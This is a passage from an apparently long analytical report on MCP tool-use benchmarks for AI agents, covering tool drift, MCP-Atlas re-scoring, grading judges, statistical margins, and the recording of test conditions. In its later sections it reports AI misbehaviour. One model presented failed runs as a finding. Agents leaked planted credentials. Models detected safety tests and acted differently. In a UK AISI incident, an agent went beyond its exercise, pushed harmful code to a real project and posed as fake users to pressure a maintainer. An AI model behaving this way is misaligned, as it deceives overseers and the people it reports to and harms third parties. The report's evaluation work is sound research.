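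A drifted result does not always change the answer to a task. For example, a search might return one extra, irrelevant article. Some tools also give different results when called twice in a row, and a single repeat is not enough to distinguish this normal variation from a lasting change. The 67% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of completed calls that had drifted in a way that matters to a test.

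### What changed in 59 tools over eleven weeks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitored 59 tools on 16 published servers as part of their work on *ProbeID*, a method for checking whether a tool still behaves like a trusted earlier version. They called each tool three times with the same inputs to measure its normal variation, then repeated the calls over the following weeks. They scored the difference from the original responses on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring details such as timestamps.

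After one day, 12 tools gave different responses. Chen and colleagues excluded two because the test software had caused their changes, and found that only four had drifted beyond their normal variation. Three of those four belonged to a weather server, where users would want new readings. The fourth recommends pages from the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud platform.

By the next check, after 22 days, Chen and colleagues had needed to reinstall four of the servers. They used the same versions as before, but three more tools now responded differently, each with new wording in an error message about invalid input. The servers depend on a software kit that accepts many versions of a validation library, across two major releases. The new installation probably selected a different version of that library, but Chen and colleagues had not recorded which version they had before.

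Changing a tool's error messages can affect a test even if the tool otherwise works as before. A model that recovers from "date must be YYYY-MM-DD" might not recover from "invalid input".

Seven of the 59 tools (12%) drifted over eleven weeks. This is far below the 67% in DynamicMCPBench, but that figure is a share of calls rather than tools. Chen and colleagues also included many local tools, such as those for reading files, whose data change only if the user changes them. Ten of the tools that looked perfectly stable had returned an error on every test call, which is little evidence that their normal results are stable.

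### Why a fixed version is not enough

Evaluators often pin a server, meaning that they record its version number and always install that version. Pinning fixes the server's own code but not the other things that determine its responses. The measurements by Chen and colleagues include an example of each:

| What changed | Example | How an evaluator could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that the server depends on | Error messages changed after a reinstall | Save the full installation, or a lockfile that lists the exact version of every dependency |
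| The service behind the server | The AWS recommender's difference score rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days | Replay recorded responses or run a private copy of the service |
| The evaluator's machine | After someone renamed a folder, a file tool listed an extra permitted directory | Run the server in a container with fixed settings |

Two other tools on the AWS server did not change over the same period, so an evaluator who checked only one tool per server could easily have missed the drift. Chen and colleagues left the renamed folder out of their count of seven because the server itself had not changed.

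An evaluator cannot pin the code of a remote server, because the operator can replace it at any time. In Afsar's August count, 49.7% of the servers in the registry were available only remotely, up from 42.6% in July.

### Realism of tools, data, consequences and tasks

The surveys are most informative about one aspect of a benchmark's realism, namely whether the descriptions, parameters and faults of its tools resemble those that agents encounter in ordinary use. Which servers a test should include depends on its purpose. A company choosing a model to work with GitHub should test candidates on the GitHub server it plans to use, even if that server is unusual. A test for an agent that has to find its own servers in a public registry should include some servers that are broken or badly described.

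Realism of data concerns the contents behind the tools, which the drift measurements show often change. A test with frozen data therefore leaves out part of ordinary use. The measurements do not cover how full people's inboxes and databases are, which Zeng and colleagues found can matter just as much.

A test has realistic consequences if an agent's actions have lasting effects and its mistakes do damage that the test can detect. The surveys show what agents could do, but not how often they cause harm. Action tools dominate Stein's download counts, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. ComplexMCP's simulated apps have more realistic consequences than the real tools in MCP-Atlas.

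The surveys provide the least evidence on whether the tasks in a test resemble the requests people make. Download counts suggest that a representative test would include a lot of programming work. But the same email server could be used to summarize unread messages or to reply to 200 customers. To find out which requests are common, researchers would need records of what people ask their agents to do, which neither registries nor download counts contain.

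## When two scores can be compared

A difference between two scores can come from the models or from the test setup. To compare models fairly, an evaluator has to keep the tasks, tools, limits and grading the same, or know how much each difference affects the scores. MCP-Atlas is a useful case because its evaluators changed their method in April 2026 and then retested many of the same models.

### The re-scoring of MCP-Atlas

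Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls per task. The old limit favoured models that call several tools in one turn. A model that makes one call per turn could make about 20 calls, while a model that makes five per turn could make about 100. The new budget allows both the same number of calls.

Eight models have scores from both before and after the change. The earlier scores come from the leaderboard that Bandi and colleagues last updated on 18 December 2025.

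| Model | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | 69.8% | +7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 67.6% | +7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 62.0% | +4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 70.3% | +16.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.5% | 50.1% | +5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8% | 59.5% | +15.7 |
| o3 Pro | 43.6% | 44.5% | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.6% | 40.2% | +5.6 |

The scores changed by different amounts, which changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 8.2 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro to 0.5 points behind it. The old gap looked decisive, but the new one is too small to show that either model is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from just behind GPT-5.1 to 9.4 points ahead.

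The other ten models on the December leaderboard have no new score. One of them is GPT-5, so its 44.5% cannot be compared with Muse Spark 1.1's 88.1% to measure progress.

Parts of Scale AI's leaderboard text still describe the old method, so the two methods are easy to confuse. The text lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 as the top performer with 62.3%, although the table gives that model 69.8%. The revised paper by Bandi and colleagues lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the main judge.

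### Why the causes are hard to separate

The models' settings may have changed too. The December leaderboard lists o3 Pro with "high" in its name, but Bandi and colleagues report that they ran it at its default reasoning setting for the revised paper. If it reasoned less the second time, that could have offset some of the benefit of the new limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have benefited from reasoning more the second time. The new leaderboard labels it "thinking", while the old one gave no setting for it and described all models as running in their default configuration.

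The new judge alone probably does not explain Gemini 3 Pro's 16.2-point gain. When Bandi and colleagues graded its answers with three recent judges, its pass rates differed by only 2.3 points. But the old judge was not one of the three and may have been much stricter.

An evaluator could measure the effect of changing judges by having the new judge grade the old answers. Suppose a model's old answers score 62% with the old judge and 65% with the new one, and a new run under the new limits scores 70%. The change of judge then accounts for three of the eight points, and everything else accounts for the other five. Regrading requires no tool calls, and with an average of 4.7 claims per task, it would take about 4,700 short judgments per model. To separate the effect of the retries from that of the call budget, the evaluator would need at least one more full run. Even then, the services behind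 the tools might have changed between runs.

### The diagnosis of failures

The explanation for the failures changed along with the scores. Bandi and colleagues attributed 56.7% of failures to tool use in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they classified only 36.7% as tool-related and the other 63.3% as cognitive, which includes misunderstanding the task, stopping too early and combining results incorrectly. They conclude that tool use is no longer the main obstacle for the best models.

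Better models could be part of the reason. The December leaderboard included several weak models, such as GPT-4o with a pass rate of 7.2% and Llama 4 Maverick with 0.8%. The revised paper covers 20 mostly newer models. Calling no tools accounted for an average of 36.0% of failures in the earlier analysis and 10.5% in the revised one.

But the choice of models can't explain the whole change. The earlier analysis put the tool-use share at roughly 47.5% to 68.5% across all the models tested. If that range included Claude Opus 4.5, which topped the leaderboard at the time, that model's share fell from at least 47.5% to 29.9% in the revised analysis. The new limits and retries may have prevented some of its tool errors, and the new categories may have relabelled others.

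The categories also overlap. Suppose a user asks for a meeting room for eight people, and the model calls `find_rooms` without the number of seats and books a room for four. The missing argument makes this a malformed call, which is a tool failure, but the ignored condition also makes it a constraint violation, which is a cognitive failure. The language model that diagnoses the failure has to choose one main cause, and its instructions cover four borderline cases but not this one.

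In the revised results, stopping too early accounts for 42.8% of failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.4% for GPT-5.4 and 36.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but less than 4% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1. One of two possible explanations, suggested by Bandi and colleagues, is that the newest models persist through the task and then make mistakes with the evidence they collect.

The last three models come from three different companies, yet they have the fewest wrong-tool errors and the most malformed calls and logical errors of all 20. Muse Spark, which scored higher than all three, does not share this pattern. The three may behave alike, but the same pattern would appear if the evaluators had used a different version of the diagnosis for them. Running one version on all the stored trajectories would show which explanation is right.

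### Judges and pass thresholds

Two judges can disagree about the same answers. Bandi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each grade all 1,000 tasks for all 20 models. The highest and lowest pass rates for a model differed by between 2.1 and 4.6 points. These are the results for the top five:

| Model tested | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 |
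|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 79.1% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

A judge that is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores but does not change the ranking. GPT-5.4 was the strictest on average, with a mean pass rate of 62.3%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini. Most of this difference disappears when one judge grades all the models, but the rest varies by model. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks second with Gemini as the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6.

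The judges do not seem to favour their own companies' models much. The Claude judge ranked the newest Claude model lower than the other judges did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than the average model from having itself as the judge. Bandi and colleagues recommend treating small changes in rank near the top as uncertainty in the grading rather than as differences in ability.

Changing the pass threshold, usually 75% of the expected claims, can also change which model scores higher. At 50%, GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 87.2% to 82.4%. At 75% they are almost level, with 70.6% and 69.8%. At 90%, Claude leads by 53.9% to 48.9%. GPT-5.4 more often covers at least half of the expected claims, while Claude more often covers nearly all of them, so which is better depends on whether the user can use a partial answer.

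Rankings at 50% and 75% are still very similar across all 20 models, with a rank correlation of 0.965, where 1 would mean identical order. The correlation is high mainly because the models differ so much in ability, so it doesn't guarantee that two neighbouring models will stay in the same order.

### Public and private tasks

Other researchers can run only the 500 public tasks in MCP-Atlas, so they may compare a score on those tasks with one on all 1,000. The size of the error depends on the model. GPT-5.5 passed 79.4% of the public tasks and 75.3% of all tasks, which implies 71.2% of the private ones. Muse Spark passed 82.4% of the public tasks and, by the same calculation, 82.0% of the private ones. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore 3 points on the public half and almost 11 on the private half.

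Across the 20 models, the public score minus the private score ranges from −0.8 to +9.6 points. Bandi and colleagues report an average gap of 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open models. They warn that these gaps are a reason for an audit, not direct evidence that a model memorised answers, because there are few models per company and the public tasks may suit some model families better.

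Dividing the tasks at random can also produce sizeable gaps. If a model passes 75% of tasks, its scores on two random halves of 500 tasks each would differ by no more than about 5.4 points in 95% of cases. All 20 models were scored on the same two halves, so 19 of them doing better on the public half does not count as 19 separate pieces of evidence that the public tasks had leaked.

### How much chance can move a score

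Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks its authors could have written. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, an approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a pass rate of 82% on 1,000 tasks, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 percentage points. For a pass rate of 50% on Toolathlon's 108 tasks, it is 9.4 points. To halve the margin, an evaluator needs four times as many tasks.

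The margins on the current MCP-Atlas leaderboard roughly match this formula, but those from December 2025 were much narrower. Bandi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a margin of 1.76 points, while the formula gives 3.0. The narrower figure may have covered a different source of variation, such as repeated grading. With the wider margins, Gemini 3 Flash would have shared first place in December instead of ranking third.

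Repeating the same tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty in a score. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5 a Toolathlon score of 61.7%, "±0.5 across trials". The ±0.5 describes how much the average changed between three runs of the same 108 tasks. Mythos 5 solved 63 tasks every time, 36 never and only nine inconsistently, so another run would change the score little. The margin for the choice of tasks, calculated from those counts, is almost nine points, so a different set of 108 tasks could change the score much more.

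The margin of error also leaves out mistakes that affect many tasks at once. If a harness cuts off long runs, testing more tasks narrows the margin but doesn't correct the error caused by the cutoff.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

If two models attempt separate sets of tasks, the margin for the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{m_A^2 + m_B^2}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their individual margins. This is already less strict than checking whether the two ranges overlap, as Scale AI does for its ranks. In October, Muse Spark 1.1 had 88.1% ± 1.95 and GLM 5.3 had 84.2% ± 2.15. The ranges overlap slightly, so the two models share first place. But the difference is 3.9 points with a margin of 2.9, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

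Models on a leaderboard usually attempt the same tasks, which allows a sharper comparison. Tasks that both models pass or both fail do not help to separate them. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only model A passes and $c$ the number that only model B passes. The difference between their pass rates and its 95% margin are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

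Suppose A passes 820 of 1,000 tasks and B passes 790. Treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 3.0 points with a margin of 3.5, so the result is inconclusive. The paired result depends on how much the models' successes overlap:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Difference | Paired margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 150 | 120 | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |

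In the first case, A is probably better at tasks of this kind. In the second, chance could explain its lead. Someone who sees only the two pass rates can't tell which case applies, so evaluators should publish the result for every task.

Pairing sometimes reduces the margin of error only slightly. In the ServiceNow experiment described earlier, Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 of 330 tasks only with the terminal and 51 only with the browser. The terminal score was therefore 1.2 points higher, with a margin of error of 6.1 points paired and 6.8 unpaired. The two margins are close because the agents often succeeded on different tasks.

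A paired comparison is fair only if both models attempt the same tasks, but tasks that use live servers may change between runs. Alternating the models, so that both attempt each task at about the same time, reduces this problem.

### Scores that developers report

Developers often publish benchmark scores for their own models, sometimes using their own version of the harness. In its system card, Anthropic reports MCP-Atlas pass rates of 83.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, but does not name the harness, judge or task set there.

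CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026), a page from a company that sells access to models, attributes these scores to Anthropic's own harness and Gemini 3.5 Flash's 83.6% to Google's. It warns readers not to compare the two. However, all three numbers also appear on Scale AI's leaderboard, identical to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs. If so, they are comparable, though the warning is sensible in general.

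In another, more worrying example from CodingFleet, GLM-5.2 scores 77.0% and trails Opus 4.8 by 0.8 points in a table from Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the gap is 4.4 points. CodingFleet is a secondary source and does not explain why the gaps differ. The cause could be the harness, the tasks or Opus 4.8's reasoning setting.

Anthropic describes its Toolathlon harness in more detail. The harness uses the original task definitions, prompts and checking scripts, but runs them with a saved copy of the financial data and fixed container images so that changes in outside services don't affect the results. Anthropic estimates that its scores are about three points higher than those from a strictly equivalent copy of the original harness.

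Claude Sonnet 4.5 has results from both harnesses:

| Toolathlon result | Li, Zhao and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Solved at least once | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| Solved every time | 20.4% | 28.7% |

The averages differ by about as much as Anthropic's estimate suggests, but the share of tasks solved every time differs by more than eight points. Stable data may have made the runs more consistent, and a higher reasoning setting could also have contributed. Anthropic ran its models at maximum effort, while the public leaderboard used the default setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so that model's two scores come from different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses.

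Anthropic also found that roughly a quarter of the tasks are impossible to satisfy as published and left them unchanged. If exactly 27 of the 108 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Mythos 5, which scored 61.7%, would have solved about 82% of the solvable tasks. A developer who repaired or removed the impossible tasks could therefore report a much higher score for an equally good model.

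A different harness can change the gap between two models by even more than it changed the scores in the Toolathlon example. OfficeQA Pro, which is not an MCP test, asks questions about old US Treasury documents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.1% when the data company Databricks gave it the documents as images, and 66.2% when Anthropic gave it extracted text. With images, Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 9.8 points. Anthropic tested a closely related model, Claude Mythos 5, with text, and it beat Opus 4.8 by only 0.9 points. Images probably make the test depend more on vision, where the newer models had improved.

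Developers sometimes get lower scores than outsiders. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents created by Surge AI, Anthropic could not reproduce Surge AI's results and got lower ones. A developer's harness can contain mistakes that lower its own models' scores, although the developer has more reason to look for these than for mistakes that raise them.

A score reported under one model's name can come from two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how safety filters affected outside tests of Claude Fable 5. The filters screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and either refused a flagged prompt or sent it to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, which an evaluator could miss.

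Suppose the filters flag 5% of tasks at random, and Fable 5 would pass 83% of the flagged tasks and Opus 4.8 would pass 82%. Sending those tasks to Opus 4.8 would lower the expected score by only 0.05 points, while refusing them would lower it by about 4. The lower score would correctly describe the product customers can buy but understate what the underlying model can do.

### The protocol version

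The revised MCP-Atlas paper cites the protocol's March 2025 specification, which is more than a year older than the July 2026 revision. But the citation doesn't establish which version the harness uses.

Whether the revision changes scores is so far a matter of inference. The most likely effect is on tasks where a model now has to carry an identifier from one call to the next. If it copies the identifier correctly 99.5% of the time and a task requires ten such steps, the chance of getting all of them right is

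$$0.995^{10} \approx 95\%$$

A model that passed 80% of these tasks before might then pass about 76%, if the old version needed no copying and the model couldn't recover from a mistake. Both the error rate and the number of steps are invented. The effect would probably be smaller for MCP-Atlas, whose tasks mostly involve looking up information. An evaluator could measure the effect by giving the same model the same tasks on two versions of a server that differ only in how they track state.

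### What to record with a score

*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) connects three existing benchmarks for websites, software repositories and small browser tasks, and proposes a detailed record for each result. For every run, the record separates the workload (the task, its environment and its verifier), the driver (whatever chooses the actions, usually a model with its prompts) and the operating setting, such as normal or heavy load. None of the three benchmarks is an MCP test, but the same record would work for one.

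At release, each reported run is tied to a freeze record, which lists the exact versions of everything that produced the run. For files such as the task list, the record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes even one word of the file, the hash changes.

The middle column of this table shows what their freeze record contains. The last column adds the details that mattered in the MCP tests above.

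| Part of the test | Freeze record | Additions for an MCP test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Suite version, hash of the task list | Public or private tasks, any tasks removed |
| Model | Driver version, model and backend identifier | Reasoning setting, any fallback model |
| Scaffold | Hash of the prompt template, version of the program that reads the model's actions | Tool definitions as the model saw them |
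| Environment | Snapshot or image identifier, repository commit | Protocol version, server dependencies, dates of live calls |
| Conditions | Operating-setting label | Limits on calls, turns and time; retry rules |
| Scoring | Verifier version | Judge model and prompt, pass threshold |
| Logs and replay | Versions of the log format and replay software | Live or recorded responses |
| Randomness | Seed policy | Number of runs, result of each task in each run |

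Zhong and colleagues also use an automatic check to decide which runs may support a claim in their paper. A run needs a complete log, a final verdict from the verifier and the required version information. Of 2,114 entries, 930 qualified. Most of the others, such as trial runs, had never been marked as results for the paper. The rule makes it harder for an evaluator to mix trial runs with real ones or to choose the more flattering result afterwards.

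A separate experiment compared two programs that manage runs of web tasks. One discards invalid or outdated results, and the other adjusts how many tasks run at once when the verifier falls behind. The first did better under normal conditions and the second under moderate load. The ranking reversed in all 12 combinations of model-serving software, seed and budget tested. Because the experiment compared management programs rather than language models, it doesn't show that load would reverse an MCP leaderboard, but it does show why the operating setting should be recorded.

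A freeze record shows how two tests differ, but it does not measure the effect of those differences. For MCP-Atlas, it would have shown that the judge, retry rules and call limit all changed between Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 62.3% and 69.8%, but not how many points each change accounted for. Evaluators who change a test should therefore run several models under both the old and the new method. One model is not enough to convert old scores into new ones, because gains vary between models, from 0.9 points for o3 Pro to 16.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Evaluators should do this before developers withdraw the older models, since nobody can run those models under the new method afterward.

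## The case for and against MCP tests as the main measure of agents

Even fully comparable MCP scores can be poor evidence of how well an agent will do the work someone wants from it, because a model that is better at calling tools may be worse at analysis. Buyers, developers and regulators therefore have to decide how much weight to give MCP scores alongside other evidence, such as people's judgments of finished work.

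### Cost, realism and openness

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Tool Engineering and Intelligence for Agentic AI in Next-Generation Communication Networks*, argue that MCP makes tools easier to connect because developers no longer have to describe each one to the model by hand. Evaluators benefit in the same way, since they can usually add a tool by connecting another server instead of rewriting the harness.

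But connecting the tools is only a small part of the work of building a test. Someone still has to write the requests, load suitable data and decide what counts as success. For MCP-Atlas, this took experts thousands of hours.

Scale AI argues for realistic testing on its MCP-Atlas leaderboard. The benchmark uses real servers, so models have to cope with real delays, error messages and data formats. A company that plans to give an agent MCP tools should learn more from such a test than from an exam. However, MCP-Atlas only partly resembles real use, since its tasks mostly read data and people often install tools that change it.

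Openness is another advantage. Scale AI publishes its harness and half of its tasks, so outsiders can look for wrong answer keys, as Cuadron and colleagues did with τ-bench. Many benchmarks are harder to check. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks of all kinds, rated one as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

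These are good reasons to run MCP tests, but using them as the main measure of agents also assumes that tool use is agents' main limitation. That was easier to believe in 2025. In the revised diagnosis of MCP-Atlas failures, most were mistakes such as misreading the task or stopping too early, which other kinds of tests can also find.

### Judgment and finished work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. They graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A model's score is the share of these standards it meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

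Some failures would be hard for a typical verifier to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models. A script could confirm that the experiment ran and that a report existed without detecting that the conclusion was wrong. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

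In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In the October results, GPT-6 Astra ranked above Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on Epoch's own tasks.

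This is evidence against relying on benchmark scores in general, and it bears on MCP tests only indirectly. The in-house test also has only 11 tasks, so turning one complete failure into a complete success would raise a model's average by nine points. A different model led on another set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

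The Remote Labor Index allows a more direct comparison with an MCP test. It measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional, in the opinion of human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three models that also have MCP-Atlas scores:

| Model | MCP-Atlas pass rate | Freelance projects completed |
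|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 6.3% |

The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on MCP-Atlas could be due to chance, but Fable 5 succeeds almost twice as often on the freelance projects. A client who knew only the MCP-Atlas scores would think the two models were equally capable and would greatly overestimate how often either one succeeds on freelance work.

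A defender of MCP tests could point out that the three models rank in the same order in both columns, but three models are weak support. The projects also include architecture, animation and audio, which MCP-Atlas does not claim to cover, so low scores on those projects do not make MCP-Atlas a bad test of office tools.

Tests of real work have limits too. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with practical usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that an agent could do a whole job. Such tests are also slow to repeat because people are paid to grade each result.

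The protocol allows MCP tests to include long projects or human grading. An evaluator could give an agent a week's work on MCP servers and have a manager assess the result. Judgment is missing because of how evaluators have built these tests so far, and adding it would sacrifice much of the speed and low cost that make MCP tests attractive. Even then, the test would cover only work that agents do through MCP, and the ServiceNow experiment showed that the same model can do much better with other tools.

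### Training on MCP servers

The standard that makes it easy to connect servers to a test also makes it easy to collect training data from them. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, assembled 1.5 million trajectories from nearly 500 real MCP servers, an average of about 3,000 per server. They did this in three steps:

1. Five language models wrote requests that the servers' tools could help with.
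2. Other model-based checks filtered out the poor requests.
3. Three "teacher" models attempted the remaining requests in two agent frameworks, using the real tools, and the software recorded what they did.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on these examples. The resulting models beat larger closed models on BFCL version 3. On MCP-Universe, they improved on the best available trade-offs, which usually means a higher score for a model of a given size.

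Both benchmarks test tool calling, so these results don't show how far the improvement carries over to other work. A model might learn to plan better, which would help with almost any task. It might instead learn how to use MCP tools in general, or learn the rules of particular servers, such as the Yahoo Finance server's date rule.

An evaluator could separate these effects by testing a model on the same kinds of work in three settings, before and after training. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that its pass rate starts at 40% in all three and rises to 60% on servers in the training data, 52% on unfamiliar servers and 42% in a terminal. Of the 20-point gain on the training servers, 8 points depend on knowing those servers, 10 depend on using MCP tools, and 2 carry over to the terminal. A developer who reported only the 20-point gain would make the model's general improvement look much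 larger than it is.

Keeping tasks private does not remove the advantage of a model that has had extra practice on the servers those tasks use. The private half of MCP-Atlas uses the same pool of public servers as the published half, so this practice could improve scores on both halves, and comparing them would not reveal the advantage. Evaluators would need some private servers, or ones that appeared after the model's training.

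Knowing a popular server well is still useful, and someone who wants an agent for GitHub benefits if it has practised with GitHub's tools. But the score becomes misleading when people read it as a measure of general ability. If MCP tests became the main measure of agents, people would be more likely to make that mistake, and developers would have more reason to train for the tests. Hong and colleagues compare such training to teaching a student to the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

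### How much room is left

The two leading models on MCP-Atlas pass about 88% and 87% of its tasks. Telling such close models apart takes many more tasks than the benchmark has. If exactly one of two models passes a share $q$ of the tasks, and their pass rates differ by $d$, the number of tasks needed for the difference to exceed its 95% margin is about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times q}{d^2}$$

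With $q = 0.06$ and $d = 0.01$, this gives about 2,300 tasks. MCP-Atlas has 1,000, and writing another 1,300 at 4.6 hours each would take experts roughly 6,000 hours. Writing harder tasks would usually be a better use of that time, because they could widen the gap as well as narrow the margin.

The latest reported scores on several MCP tests were much further from the ceiling than those on MCP-Atlas. Claude Mythos 5 averaged 61.7% on Toolathlon in June, and the best model on DynamicMCPBench solved 51.2%. Saturation is therefore more of a problem for MCP-Atlas than for MCP tests as a group.

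Agents also struggle with office work across many applications outside MCP. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers more than 600 private tasks in 47 simulated apps, which agents reach through ordinary web APIs. Grading is based only on the data the agent leaves behind, not on its reply. On the human resources tasks, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 43.33%.

Low scores can overstate the room for improvement, though, if some tasks are impossible, as in Toolathlon. An organisation that makes one MCP benchmark its main measure will also have to replace it whenever it saturates, and run several models on both the old and new tests each time.

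### Catching credentials in the wrong place

A pass rate leaves out much of what an MCP harness can record. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a harness to test whether agents carry passwords and access keys to places where they don't belong. The tests involve no attacker and only trustworthy servers, so the danger comes from combining steps that are harmless on their own.

One task, for example, is to write a report on the software a project uses, which may lead the agent to read a configuration file that also contains an access key. If the agent copies the key into the report, which does not need it, anyone who can open the report can use the key. A verifier that checks only for a finished report will still count the run as a success.

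The test works as follows:

1. The harness creates a fresh workspace and plants fake credentials in its files and databases. They look real, but each is a unique string.
2. The agent does an ordinary task with up to eight servers, including ones for files, a database, a browser and a command shell.
3. The harness records every call and searches for the planted strings. If the agent reads one and later writes it somewhere else, the software flags the run.
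4. The analysis sets aside tasks that require copying credentials, such as "copy everything" to a new folder. In the remaining tasks, the agent could have left the credentials out.

Li and colleagues ran five models on 147 tasks in several versions of the workspace, for a total of 3,615 runs. When the agent could have left the credentials out, the share of flagged runs ranged from 11.5% to 41.3%, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the route the data took, and tasks that moved data out of a browser were especially risky. Across the models, the type of route predicted leaks better than the model did. A benchmark with more browser tasks could therefore make every model look more prone to leaks.

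Instructions in the prompt helped, but unevenly. In the best case, the rate fell to 0.3% while 80.5% of runs still produced the requested work. General reminders to be careful had little effect, and the same instructions worked better for some models than others.

The measurement can undercount or overcount leaks. An exact search for a planted string would miss a key that the agent had encoded first. An attempt to gain extra permissions counts as a warning sign even if no credential moved. Li and colleagues also define the rate in their harmless control workspaces as zero, so those runs cannot show how often the method raises false alarms.

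One of the better arguments for MCP as a test harness is that every call passes through one client, so the evaluator can follow a piece of data from server to server. This tracing is also an argument against making a single pass rate the main measure, because it can reveal that a run completed the task but leaked a key.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluators also check agents for dangerous behaviour. The results are less informative if a model suspects a test and acts differently because of it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), reports that OpenAI found its newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

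A model that suspects it is being tested does not always act differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines a second figure for Mythos 5.2, from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then decided whether awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. The judge found this influence in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in ordinary use.

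An incident at UK AISI shows why the direction matters. In July 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and allowed it to use the internet. In one run, the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It proposed a code change with harmful code in it, then posed as several different users who urged the maintainer to approve the change. It called the people involved "personas".

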